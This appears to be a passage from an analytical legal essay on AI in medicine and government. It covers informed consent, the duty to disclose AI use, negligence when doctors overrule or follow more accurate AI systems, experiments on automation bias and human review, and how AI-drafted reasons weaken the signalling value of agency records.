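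The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This is an emergency that can injure both mother and baby, although the chance of serious injury to the baby was much smaller. A planned caesarean would have carried very little risk for either of them. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the risk because she believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby was seriously injured during the birth. The court held that the obstetrician should have discussed the risk and the option of a caesarean.

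The British test also covers risks that the doctor knows, or should know, matter to the particular patient. The court took this part of the test from an Australian case about an operation that could blind a woman in one eye, when she was already blind in the other. A standard leaflet would leave out such a risk, while a language model with access to her records might well identify it. The judges also warned that "bombarding the patient with technical information" does not fulfil the duty, and neither does routinely collecting a signature. A 30-page AI-written explanation that the patient signs unread would fail for both reasons.

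Doctors do not have to discuss every treatment that exists. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the death of a man who had gone to hospital with chest pain. His family argued that the cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had judged them inappropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. The court ruled that a doctor may leave out an alternative if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the view that it is unreasonable for the patient. In the court's example, a doctor who reasonably rules out six of ten possible treatments has to tell the patient about only the other four.

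Software could do this narrowing without anyone noticing. Suppose a system filters out six of ten treatments and shows the doctor only the other four. The patient then chooses from a list that no human drew up. The rule in *McCulloch* protects a doctor who has taken a view about the alternatives, but this doctor has formed no view on the six she never saw. A court might still excuse her if responsible doctors would also have rejected them, but the fact that a treatment wasn't on the screen would be a weak defence if any competent doctor would have offered it.

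### Telling the patient about the AI

A patient with prostate cancer can often choose between surgery and monitoring. Cohen imagines a doctor who recommends surgery and carefully explains its risks, but doesn't mention that an AI system suggested it. He concludes that American courts would generally not hold the doctor liable for the omission. Nobody expects doctors to list the half-remembered lectures, journal articles and last 30 patients that inform their advice, and an AI recommendation looks like one more input of this kind.

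Other comparisons are less favourable to the doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient agreed to surgery by one urologist, but two of his colleagues operated instead. The court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. An AI system that in effect makes the recommendation is a bit like the undisclosed colleagues, especially if the doctor adopts its advice automatically. But most such cases concern operations rather than advice. Courts have also sometimes required doctors to reveal financial interests that could affect their judgment, so a hospital that installed a system to save money might have more to disclose than one that installed it to improve diagnoses. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when the patient asks is in an even weaker position.

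Cohen suggests that a doctor's duty to disclose reliance on a system nobody can explain might depend on whether anyone has properly tested it. Any patient would want to know if their doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but mainly because there is no reason to think the toy works. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose trials they have never read, relying on the regulator's approval. Cohen isn't sure, however, that reasonable patients would want to know only about untested systems.

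Surveys suggest that many patients care about AI use itself. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites polls in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. This weakens Cohen's conclusion in states with a patient-based standard. However, patients may want to know about AI use without treating it as a reason to refuse an operation. Patients who sue must also usually show that an undisclosed risk came about and that they, or a prudent person in their position, would have refused the treatment. A patient who would have asked for a second opinion and heard the same advice from a human will struggle to show that they would have refused.

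Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, offers a narrower ground for disclosure under *Montgomery*. The extra risk of misdiagnosis may be material if the system is known to perform worse for a defined group that includes the patient. For example, a system might miss 5% of skin cancers overall but 20% in people with dark skin. A dark-skinned patient with a negative result has good reason to want the 20% figure. Berz thinks the duty may not arise if nobody has tested the system on the patient's group, because the uncertainty is too abstract. This would give hospitals a reason not to test, although after *Bridges* a British public hospital that avoided testing could breach its equality duty.

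Some states have passed disclosure laws instead of waiting for courts to rule. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health, but exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. Cohen's doctor would have to mention the AI system under the Texas law, but not under California's, because she considered the recommendation and then advised the patient in her own words.

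### Who may hold the conversation

In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court gave the strictest answer to whether doctors may delegate the consent conversation. Toms, who had operated on Mrs Shinal's brain, testified that he did not delegate these conversations, saying "I have to hear it, I have to know it." The trial judge told the jury that it could count information she had received from his qualified staff. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the duty is non-delegable in the strong sense, so the surgeon must perform it in person as well as answer for it. The majority reasoned that a doctor cannot be confident that the patient understands without a direct exchange.

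The vote was 4–3. Justice Baer wrote in dissent that the law "simply does not support such a proposition", as quoted by Robeznieks in *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”*. The state legislature amended the rule four years later, and the governor signed the change on 30 June 2021, according to Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017*. Doctors there may now delegate the task to a "qualified practitioner". The Pennsylvania House Committee on Appropriations' *Fiscal Note* lists who qualifies, including physician assistants, nurses, midwives and doctors in training. Post & Schell's *Pennsylvania Amends MCARE Informed Consent Provisions* adds that if a patient asks for the doctor performing the procedure to answer a question, that doctor must then obtain the consent.

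The list does not include software. A Pennsylvania surgeon could use an AI system to prepare a patient for the conversation, but a qualified human would still have to obtain the consent. The amendment shows that the legislature did not think the surgeon's personal involvement was essential, but nothing in it suggests that the legislators considered machines.

British doctors may delegate too. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* tells them to choose a person who is trained, knows the treatment and its alternatives, and can hold a proper dialogue. The delegating doctor stays responsible for making sure the patient has had the necessary information. A hospital could test an AI system's knowledge of the treatment and its alternatives, and could program it to pass difficult questions to a doctor. The delegate must also feel competent to do the job, which is hard to apply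 to software. The nearest equivalent would be a system that reliably flags questions it can't answer, which a hospital could also test.

In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) consider handing some consent conversations to a chatbot. They note that hospitals already give much of this work to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. The chatbot should therefore be compared with a hurried junior doctor, not an ideal surgeon. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu describe a later version of the proposal, in which the system would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery, when they have time to think. No regulator had approved such a tool when they wrote.

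The experiments so far are small or limited, but their results on patient understanding are encouraging. The systematic review *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues with patients due for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. One group went through the usual consent process with a doctor, while the other could ask GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones, questions. Both groups were about equally satisfied, but the AI group understood the risks significantly better. That matters under *Montgomery*, where the aim is for the patient to understand. Some of the benefit may have come from having more opportunity to ask questions.

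The same review describes a study by Teasdale and colleagues in which people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing an operation with GPT-4 in a simulated consultation. Afterwards, 86% thought the information was clear and 71% felt informed enough to decide, but only 57% felt respected and would recommend the process. These percentages match six, five and four out of seven, so the study may have had as few as seven participants.

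*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) randomly assigned 376 people in the UK to read the same consent conversation, labelled as the work of an AI system called Consent-GPT, a junior doctor or the treating surgeon. About 88% of those who saw the AI label thought the consent was valid, compared with 96% for the junior doctor and 98% for the surgeon. Satisfaction was about 60% for the AI system and over 90% for each human. The wording was identical, so worse information cannot explain these gaps. Some participants probably thought that a patient deserves a human's attention, which resembles the claim to consideration that Leib and Galoob attribute to beneficiaries of a trust. But the participants were reading a transcript, and people facing surgery might care more, or less, about who explains it.

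None of these studies directly tested whether an AI system can influence the choice itself. Montgomery's obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning the risk of stuck shoulders, and a hospital could build the same policy into a system's instructions and apply it to every patient. It could also do this by accident, for instance by choosing the chatbot version with the fewest patient cancellations. But a chatbot can leave a complete transcript, which would give a patient who suspected that the hospital had steered her much better evidence than the brief note and signature that may be the only record of a conversation with a doctor.

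### Disagreeing with a more accurate machine

English courts mostly judge diagnosis and treatment by the standards of the medical profession. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no muscle relaxant and did not hold him down. Doctors at the time differed on whether to take these precautions. The case established that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

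*Bolitho* (1997) made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that when experts defend a practice by comparing its risks and benefits, their view is reasonable only if they have actually weighed them. This requirement applies to the experts, so a doctor who follows a sound practice out of habit, without weighing anything, is normally safe from liability.

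*Bolitho* shows how little a doctor's own deliberation may matter. A small boy was struggling to breathe, and the hospital admitted that a doctor had been negligent in not coming when a nurse called, but it still won the case. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the House of Lords accepted that this would have been a defensible choice. As in *Tatum*, the defendant escaped liability despite a bad process because a defensible one would have led to the same result.

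AI systems now diagnose some kinds of cases better than most doctors. Berz cites a Max Planck study of 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined doctors and models did best, because doctors and models made different mistakes. She also cites Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), which reports that the company's diagnostic system was right in up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times as often as experienced physicians, and at lower cost.

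Even a much smaller gap in accuracy matters when the physician and the system disagree. Suppose they work through the same 100 cases, and the physician is right in 50 and the system in 80. If they are never both wrong, the system alone is right in 50 cases, the physician alone in 20, and both in 30. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system about 71% of the time (50 out of 70). This is the best case for the physician, because the system's share is higher if they are both wrong in some cases.

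Berz nevertheless argues that a doctor who rejects such a system's advice is not automatically negligent. In her view, a duty to follow the advice can arise only if

- regulators have approved the system and it suits the patient,
- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, has endorsed it, and
- the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

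Even then, the doctor may depart from the advice but must give a reason based on evidence, such as a known bias in the training data, rather than on unease alone.

Berz argues that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. This argument is strong when the gap is small or when a specialist is working in her own field, but much weaker when the gap is as wide as the one Microsoft reported. However, written cases leave out things a doctor may notice at the bedside, such as signs that a patient is hiding how much he drinks. A doctor has good reason to overrule the system when it lacks such information, but not to ignore it generally.

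Berz also argues that the law is concerned with the particular patient, not the average one. This seems less convincing, because a doctor's judgment about one patient also rests on experience with others. She is right that good average accuracy can hide poor results for minorities or people with rare conditions, but separate accuracy figures for each group would address this. With these, a doctor could rely on the system for patients in groups for which it is accurate and be more careful with the rest.

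For now, the *Bolam* test gives considerable protection to doctors who ignore AI, since many responsible colleagues do the same. *Bolitho* could reduce that protection. Berz points out that courts have already found it illogical not to refer a patient for available tests when there was a small chance of serious harm. A duty to investigate a credible AI warning is much easier to defend than a duty to follow the AI's advice, because a warning can deserve a response even if it is probably wrong. Suppose an AI system flags a possible blood clot that the doctor considers unlikely, and past flags of this kind were right 5% of the time. A scan costs £300, and missing a clot causes harm worth £100,000. The expected harm of doing nothing is 0.05 × £100,000, or £5,000, which is far more than the cost of the scan, so the doctor should order it. English judges do not use a formula like this, but they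 balance the same considerations.

Doctors can also be negligent by following a system too readily. Berz imagines a system that misses a brain tumour, so the doctor looks no further and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the system, the doctor would start with a strong defence. She would lose much of that protection if she had used the system outside its intended purpose, used it on a type of patient for whom nobody had validated it, or overlooked symptoms or test results that suggested a tumour. Berz thinks that when an error could cause grave harm and the system offers no discernible rationale, the doctor may have to check its answer by conventional means.

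This does not require the doctor to understand how the system works inside. Berz accepts reliance on an inscrutable result if an examination or laboratory test independently confirms it. The doctor mainly needs to know where the system performs well and where it fails, much as a pension committee needs to know whether a valuer is competent. Berz's article leaves out generative models, which can easily supply the rationale she asks for. But a doctor who reads a fluent explanation may feel she has checked the diagnosis when she has only read an argument for it. Clinicians sometimes follow wrong AI advice.

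Doctors who use these systems also need to record what the system advised and why they accepted or rejected it. Berz cites *Keefe* (2010), in which an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence about the noise more favourably. A court might treat a hospital similarly if it deleted AI output that it had a duty to keep. A missing record proves much less if the hospital had no such duty. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use those systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Many patients sue later than that, so a hospital that keeps the logs only that long could lose its best evidence that the doctor considered the advice.

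## Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

In most of the legal answers so far, a person reviews the AI system's output before a decision is made. For example, a doctor checks the diagnosis, an official approves the draft, or a committee questions the forecast. This review satisfies a personal-judgment requirement only if the reviewer forms their own view, and it improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Most experiments on how people review AI advice have used doctors as participants.

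### Doctors given right and wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

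Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably prevent its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got error-free suggestions. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

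If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Automation bias may not explain all of that drop, because no group worked without AI, and a doctor who recognised and ignored the bad advice would still have missed the help that the other group received. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and participants were significantly less accurate with incorrect advice than at baseline.

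*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the most dramatic figures, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would buy a product with the 30% error rate used for the last 40 mammograms.

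A more recent trial of a real system found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), partly because the system made few mistakes. It was wrong 120 times, and in 12 of those cases (10%) a pathologist went wrong by adopting its error.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

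Newer models have increased the benefit, but the gap remains. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 US generalist doctors to write treatment plans for cases based on real questions to specialists. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still worse than leading models alone. Those who used the model exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average, and their own reasoning led them to leave out many of its good suggestions, including things the patient needed. Their reasoning also contributed something, since their plans combined with all the model's suggestions would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model did.

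### When review improves accuracy

A reviewer can correct the AI system's wrong answers and can also overturn its right ones. If the system is right in a share A of cases, the reviewer overturns a share o of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, then:

accuracy after review = A × (1 − o) + (1 − A) × c

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer overturns 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.855 + 0.03, or 88.5%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 30 errors and introduces 45. Other numbers give different results:

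| AI alone | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 30% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 30% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 60% | 91.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 30% | 92.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 60% | 98.6% |

Review helps only if c ÷ o is greater than A ÷ (1 − A). For a system that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must be more than 99, so even a reviewer who corrected every error would do harm by overturning slightly more than 1% of the right answers. The reviewer in the first example improves any system that is right less than about 86% of the time and reduces the accuracy of any system above that level. A rule requiring that review could therefore help patients at first, then harm them if a software update raised the system's accuracy above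 86%.

The dermatology trial allows the same calculation with real data. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the system was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up wrong in 67 of those 644 cases (10%) and right in 31 of the 92 that the system got wrong (34%). To match the system's accuracy, the second rate had to be seven times the first, but it was just over three times. The doctors' final answers were right in 608 cases, which is 87 more than they got right alone and 36 fewer than if they had copied the system every time. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving doctors AI, though it gives little support for having them check its advice.

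This pattern is fairly general. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises a JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, which relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results where people outperformed AI, but produced worse results than AI alone where AI outperformed people. Two of Emanuel's co-authors have financial interests in medical AI, but they did not conduct the meta-analysis.

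### Judges with scores and drafts

Judges seem less inclined than doctors to follow AI advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and finds no evidence of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Other studies found that judges often overrode the scores, and in one, the scores' influence declined over time.

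Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on what the judge knows that the score leaves out. In a study of 62 judges, those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

A fluent draft may affect judges differently from a score. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, some of whom received JudgeGPT, a research and drafting assistant, and training in how to use it. In a district where about 20% of judges were in this group, courts resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. If all the extra cases came from those judges, each resolved nearly a third more, which is surprisingly large for a drafting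 tool. Appeals per case fell slightly. A language model compared opinions the same judges wrote before and after the experiment, and rated the later opinion better in 59% of pairs for the JudgeGPT group and 42% for the control group.

None of these measures shows whether a judge would notice a mistake in a draft. A wrong but well-written judgment could score highly, and many litigants cannot afford to appeal. Training did shift judges' use of AI from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to check, towards tasks such as improving their own text. Elsewhere, two judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS.

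### Changing how people review

One possible remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this with 70 US clinicians. Those who saw the AI system's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but those who saw the analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

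This result is only weak evidence against deciding first, because the trial did not plant errors in the advice, and deciding first should help mainly when the advice is wrong. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs such as making people decide first or wait for the advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also leaves written evidence that the reviewer had their own view, which could matter in court even if the practice does not improve accuracy.

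When the clinician went first in Everett and colleagues' study, the system saw the clinician's answer before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the system went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so the system should not see the clinician's answer until it has given its own.

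Explanations do not reliably stop reviewers from following wrong AI advice. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether the cited sources supported the system's answer. When the system was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that one did. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so part of the difference may be due to doctors who already found the answer persuasive rating its sources generously. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

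There is less evidence on time limits. Rastogi and colleagues found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) that people given more seconds per decision were better at departing from an AI system's wrong predictions. The participants were members of the public doing a simple prediction task. Even so, reviews as short as those alleged in Gaza or at Cigna would probably catch few errors.

### Having to justify a decision

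Courts that review how someone decided rely on the idea that people think better when they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on this idea in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, entitled to ask, and interested in both accuracy and how they decided. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

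Judicial review meets several of these conditions. Officials know in advance that someone may sue, and judges ask about the process. But reviewers usually answer to an employer, whose preference is often obvious. In Wagner's example of the health insurer, staff had to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, this would teach staff to agree. Asking for reasons whether staff agree or disagree, or for a random sample of all decisions, would at least remove that incentive.

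In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students doing simulated flight tasks made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This was accountability for results, not for process. In 2017, Chang and colleagues reported an experiment that randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Although earlier research had mostly favoured process accountability, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

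Unlike forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, commanders and judges may never find out, so they often can't be held accountable for results. Where results are known, as with many diagnoses, an organisation that checks only whether its reviewers wrote good reasons probably loses some accuracy.

### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may also get worse with time. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

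If the finding holds up, it weakens the case for relying on human review in the long run. A reviewer who once corrected 30% of a system's errors might correct only 15% after several years of mostly agreeing with it. If the system is still right 90% of the time and the reviewer still overturns 5% of its right answers, accuracy would fall from 88.5% to 87%. Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill, but some patients would get less accurate service during that practice.

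### Requiring review that lowers accuracy

A duty to review every case can therefore cause avoidable mistakes. In the 90% example, 15 more people in every 1,000 get a wrong answer because the law requires a reviewer. This is hard to justify if the duty exists to protect those people. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. But a patient who would rather see a doctor might change their mind on learning that the doctor made the diagnosis less accurate.

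A better defence is that errors differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of the system's 100 errors would each do 100 units of harm and the other 90 would do one unit each, for a total of 1,090. The reviewer corrects 30 errors, including five of the serious ones, and introduces 45 minor ones. Accuracy still falls to 88.5%, but total harm falls to 610. This defence needs evidence that reviewers are good at spotting serious errors. Wu and colleagues found that over 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as a test the model failed to recommend. A reviewer may not notice what is missing from a sensible-looking plan.

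Measuring accuracy also requires a known right answer. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model nearly the same experimental cases that human judges had decided, and both the model and a group of students followed the law more accurately than the judges did. The study concludes that whether AI could replace judges may depend less on technical progress than on old disagreements about what judging is. If a judge departs from precedent to avoid an unjust result, one evaluator will count that as an error and another as a success. Evaluators will also disagree when a commander weighs civilian deaths against a military gain. In such decisions, there may be no agreed loss of accuracy to weigh against the value of human judgment.

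People may also be entitled to have someone consider their case, as Leib and Galoob argue the beneficiaries of fiduciaries are. Such an entitlement could justify accepting some extra errors, but only if the reviewer really considers the case.

For questions with checkable answers, a duty to review everything seems indefensible once someone has shown, on real cases, that the system does better alone. Few systems have passed such a test, since most of the evidence comes from written cases. Dropping the duty need not mean removing people, who could still review the cases the system flags as uncertain. Suppose the 90% system flags 200 of every 1,000 cases and is right in 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest. If the reviewer from the first example, who lowered accuracy by reviewing everything, sees only the flagged cases, overall accuracy rises to 91.8%.

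Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to do what a machine does badly, and wrongly expect to get the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, the combination creates new problems, such as inattention. They also distinguish nine roles that a human might have, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting people's dignity, slowing the process down and merely being a "warm body". These roles have different requirements, so someone correcting errors needs time, information and the power to overrule the system, while someone there to treat a patient with respect may not need that power. Crootof and colleagues want the law to specify the person's role and to regulate the whole system, including its design, the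 staff and the organisation.

One of the nine roles is accountability, but Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, says the human reviewer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the system had failed to classify her correctly and the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver was at fault, but lapses of attention are predictable when people watch a mostly reliable machine for long stretches. Htin adds that if a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns no human can see, its doctors cannot check those findings by looking at the same scan.

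Htin would make the organisations that deploy these systems responsible for designing a workable review and training reviewers on what the systems' failures look like. A non-delegable duty also encourages organisations to make review work, because a hospital that must pay whether the doctor or the software was at fault has a reason to measure how many errors its doctors catch and how many they add.

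## What happens when written reasons become cheap

A reviewer who has to explain a decision in writing can now ask a language model to write the explanation. Good explanations used to take a lot of work, especially at US agencies, which could spend months compiling evidence and drafting a statement that would survive *State Farm* review. The duty to give reasons may have worked partly because of that effort, which discouraged agencies from pursuing rules they cared little about and made officials think.

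### An expensive record as a signal

Judges often can't tell whether an agency's science is right. The political scientist Martin Shapiro complained in 1988 that agencies presented their guesses in "costumes of technocratic rationality". But Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, argued that an elaborate record could help even a judge who understood none of it. An agency has limited staff and money, so it will produce such a record only if it values the rule highly. If the judge shares some of the agency's goals, a rule the agency values highly is more likely to be one the judge would approve of with full information.

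Suppose an agency values one rule at 100 and another at 20, and a record good enough for a court costs 50. The agency pursues only the first rule, because the record would cost more than the second is worth. A judge who sees a good record can therefore infer that the rule is worth at least 50 to the agency. If AI cuts the cost to 10, both rules are worth pursuing. The judge then sees equally good records for both and can no longer tell which one matters more to the agency.

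An example from Stephenson shows how the resources an agency spends on a record can change a ruling. A judge thinks a workplace safety rule is equally likely to save any number of lives from 0 to 20 a year. The agency knows the true number and thinks the rule worthwhile above 12, while the judge would require 18. When the agency adopts the rule, the judge can infer that the number is between 12 and 20, but the average of that range is 16, which is too low. If the agency also compiled a record, using resources it values as much as saving four lives a year, the number must be at least 16. The average rises to 18, and the judge upholds the rule.

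If AI cut the cost of that record by four fifths, as in the first example, the range would start at 12.8 and the average would be 16.4. A judge who knew about the cut would strike down the rule, even if it would really save 19 lives, while a judge who didn't know would uphold rules that save 13.

Stephenson concedes that judges don't describe their work this way, and he does not think signalling is the only purpose of a record. But judges do mention how much an agency wrote. In 1997 a federal appeals court quoted with approval a trial judge's observation that the government had at least ten pages, and usually 20 to 30, of scientific study and explanation on each of the plaintiffs' claims. A language model can produce 30 pages on each claim in minutes. Stephenson's assumption that a judge could distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from something interns put together in a couple of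 days was reasonable in 2006, but it is much less so now.

His theory includes a possible remedy. When an agency becomes better at producing records, judges who notice will expect more impressive ones, so the agency gains nothing in the long run. A court could in principle demand a record five times as elaborate, which would bring the cost back to 50. But the judge would have to know the agency had used AI, which agencies don't reliably disclose. An agency that still wrote everything by hand would have to spend 250, and someone would have to read the more elaborate record. Courts would do better to give weight to work that AI has not made cheap, such as a field trial or new measurements.

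Opponents of a rule can use AI too. The law professor Thomas McGarity, whom Stephenson quotes, complained that companies hired consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a rule, and that agencies were afraid to leave any attack unanswered. A trade association could now generate 5,000 specific objections overnight, and the agency could use AI to draft answers to most of them. The record would be much longer, but the judge would learn little from it about how either side valued the rule.

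Losing this filter has an upside, because it has probably stopped some good rules as well as bad ones. An agency does all the work of producing its record but gets little of the public benefit, so the rule it values at 20 might be worth far more to everyone else.

### Writing as part of thinking

Dooling (2025) argues in *Ghostwriting the Government* that an official can breach a duty to reason by letting someone else write the reasons. Judges sometimes find, when they start writing an opinion, that they can't justify their first view of the case. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," she explains in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She was surprised to find that regulators have a stronger legal duty to write out their reasons than judges or legislators do. She thinks the duty rules out even editing an outsider's draft, because a busy editor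 is likely to accept its framing.

Long-accepted practices are a problem for this argument. Agency heads sign rules that their staff wrote, judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and agencies pay contractors to help with both text and analysis. If thinking happens mainly in the writing, the people who sign these documents may not have done much of the thinking.

Dooling replies that a rule is the work of the whole agency, so a Cabinet secretary does not have to draft it. This argument fits the Administrative Procedure Act better than it fits a statute like the one in *Morgan*, which named the Secretary. It could also cover a judge's clerk, though people who go to court may expect a judge to do more of the reasoning than a Cabinet secretary does. Dooling accepts that agencies should not outsource the explanation and analysis of a rule to contractors either, since they are outsiders.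 Her position is consistent, but judges may hesitate to adopt a theory that casts doubt on so many existing rules.

She also counts AI systems as outside interests, alongside lobbyists, but the comparison is imperfect. American judges sometimes sign opinions that one of the parties drafted, and critics object partly because the party that drafted the opinion wanted a particular result. A model that an agency runs for itself does not represent an outside party, although an official can produce the same slant by asking it for the strongest defence of the rule.

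A better reason to distinguish a junior lawyer from a model is that the lawyer belongs to the agency. If she finds while drafting that the evidence doesn't support the rule, someone at the agency knows. A model's output can identify the same problem, but nobody at the agency knows about it until a person reads the output and takes it seriously.

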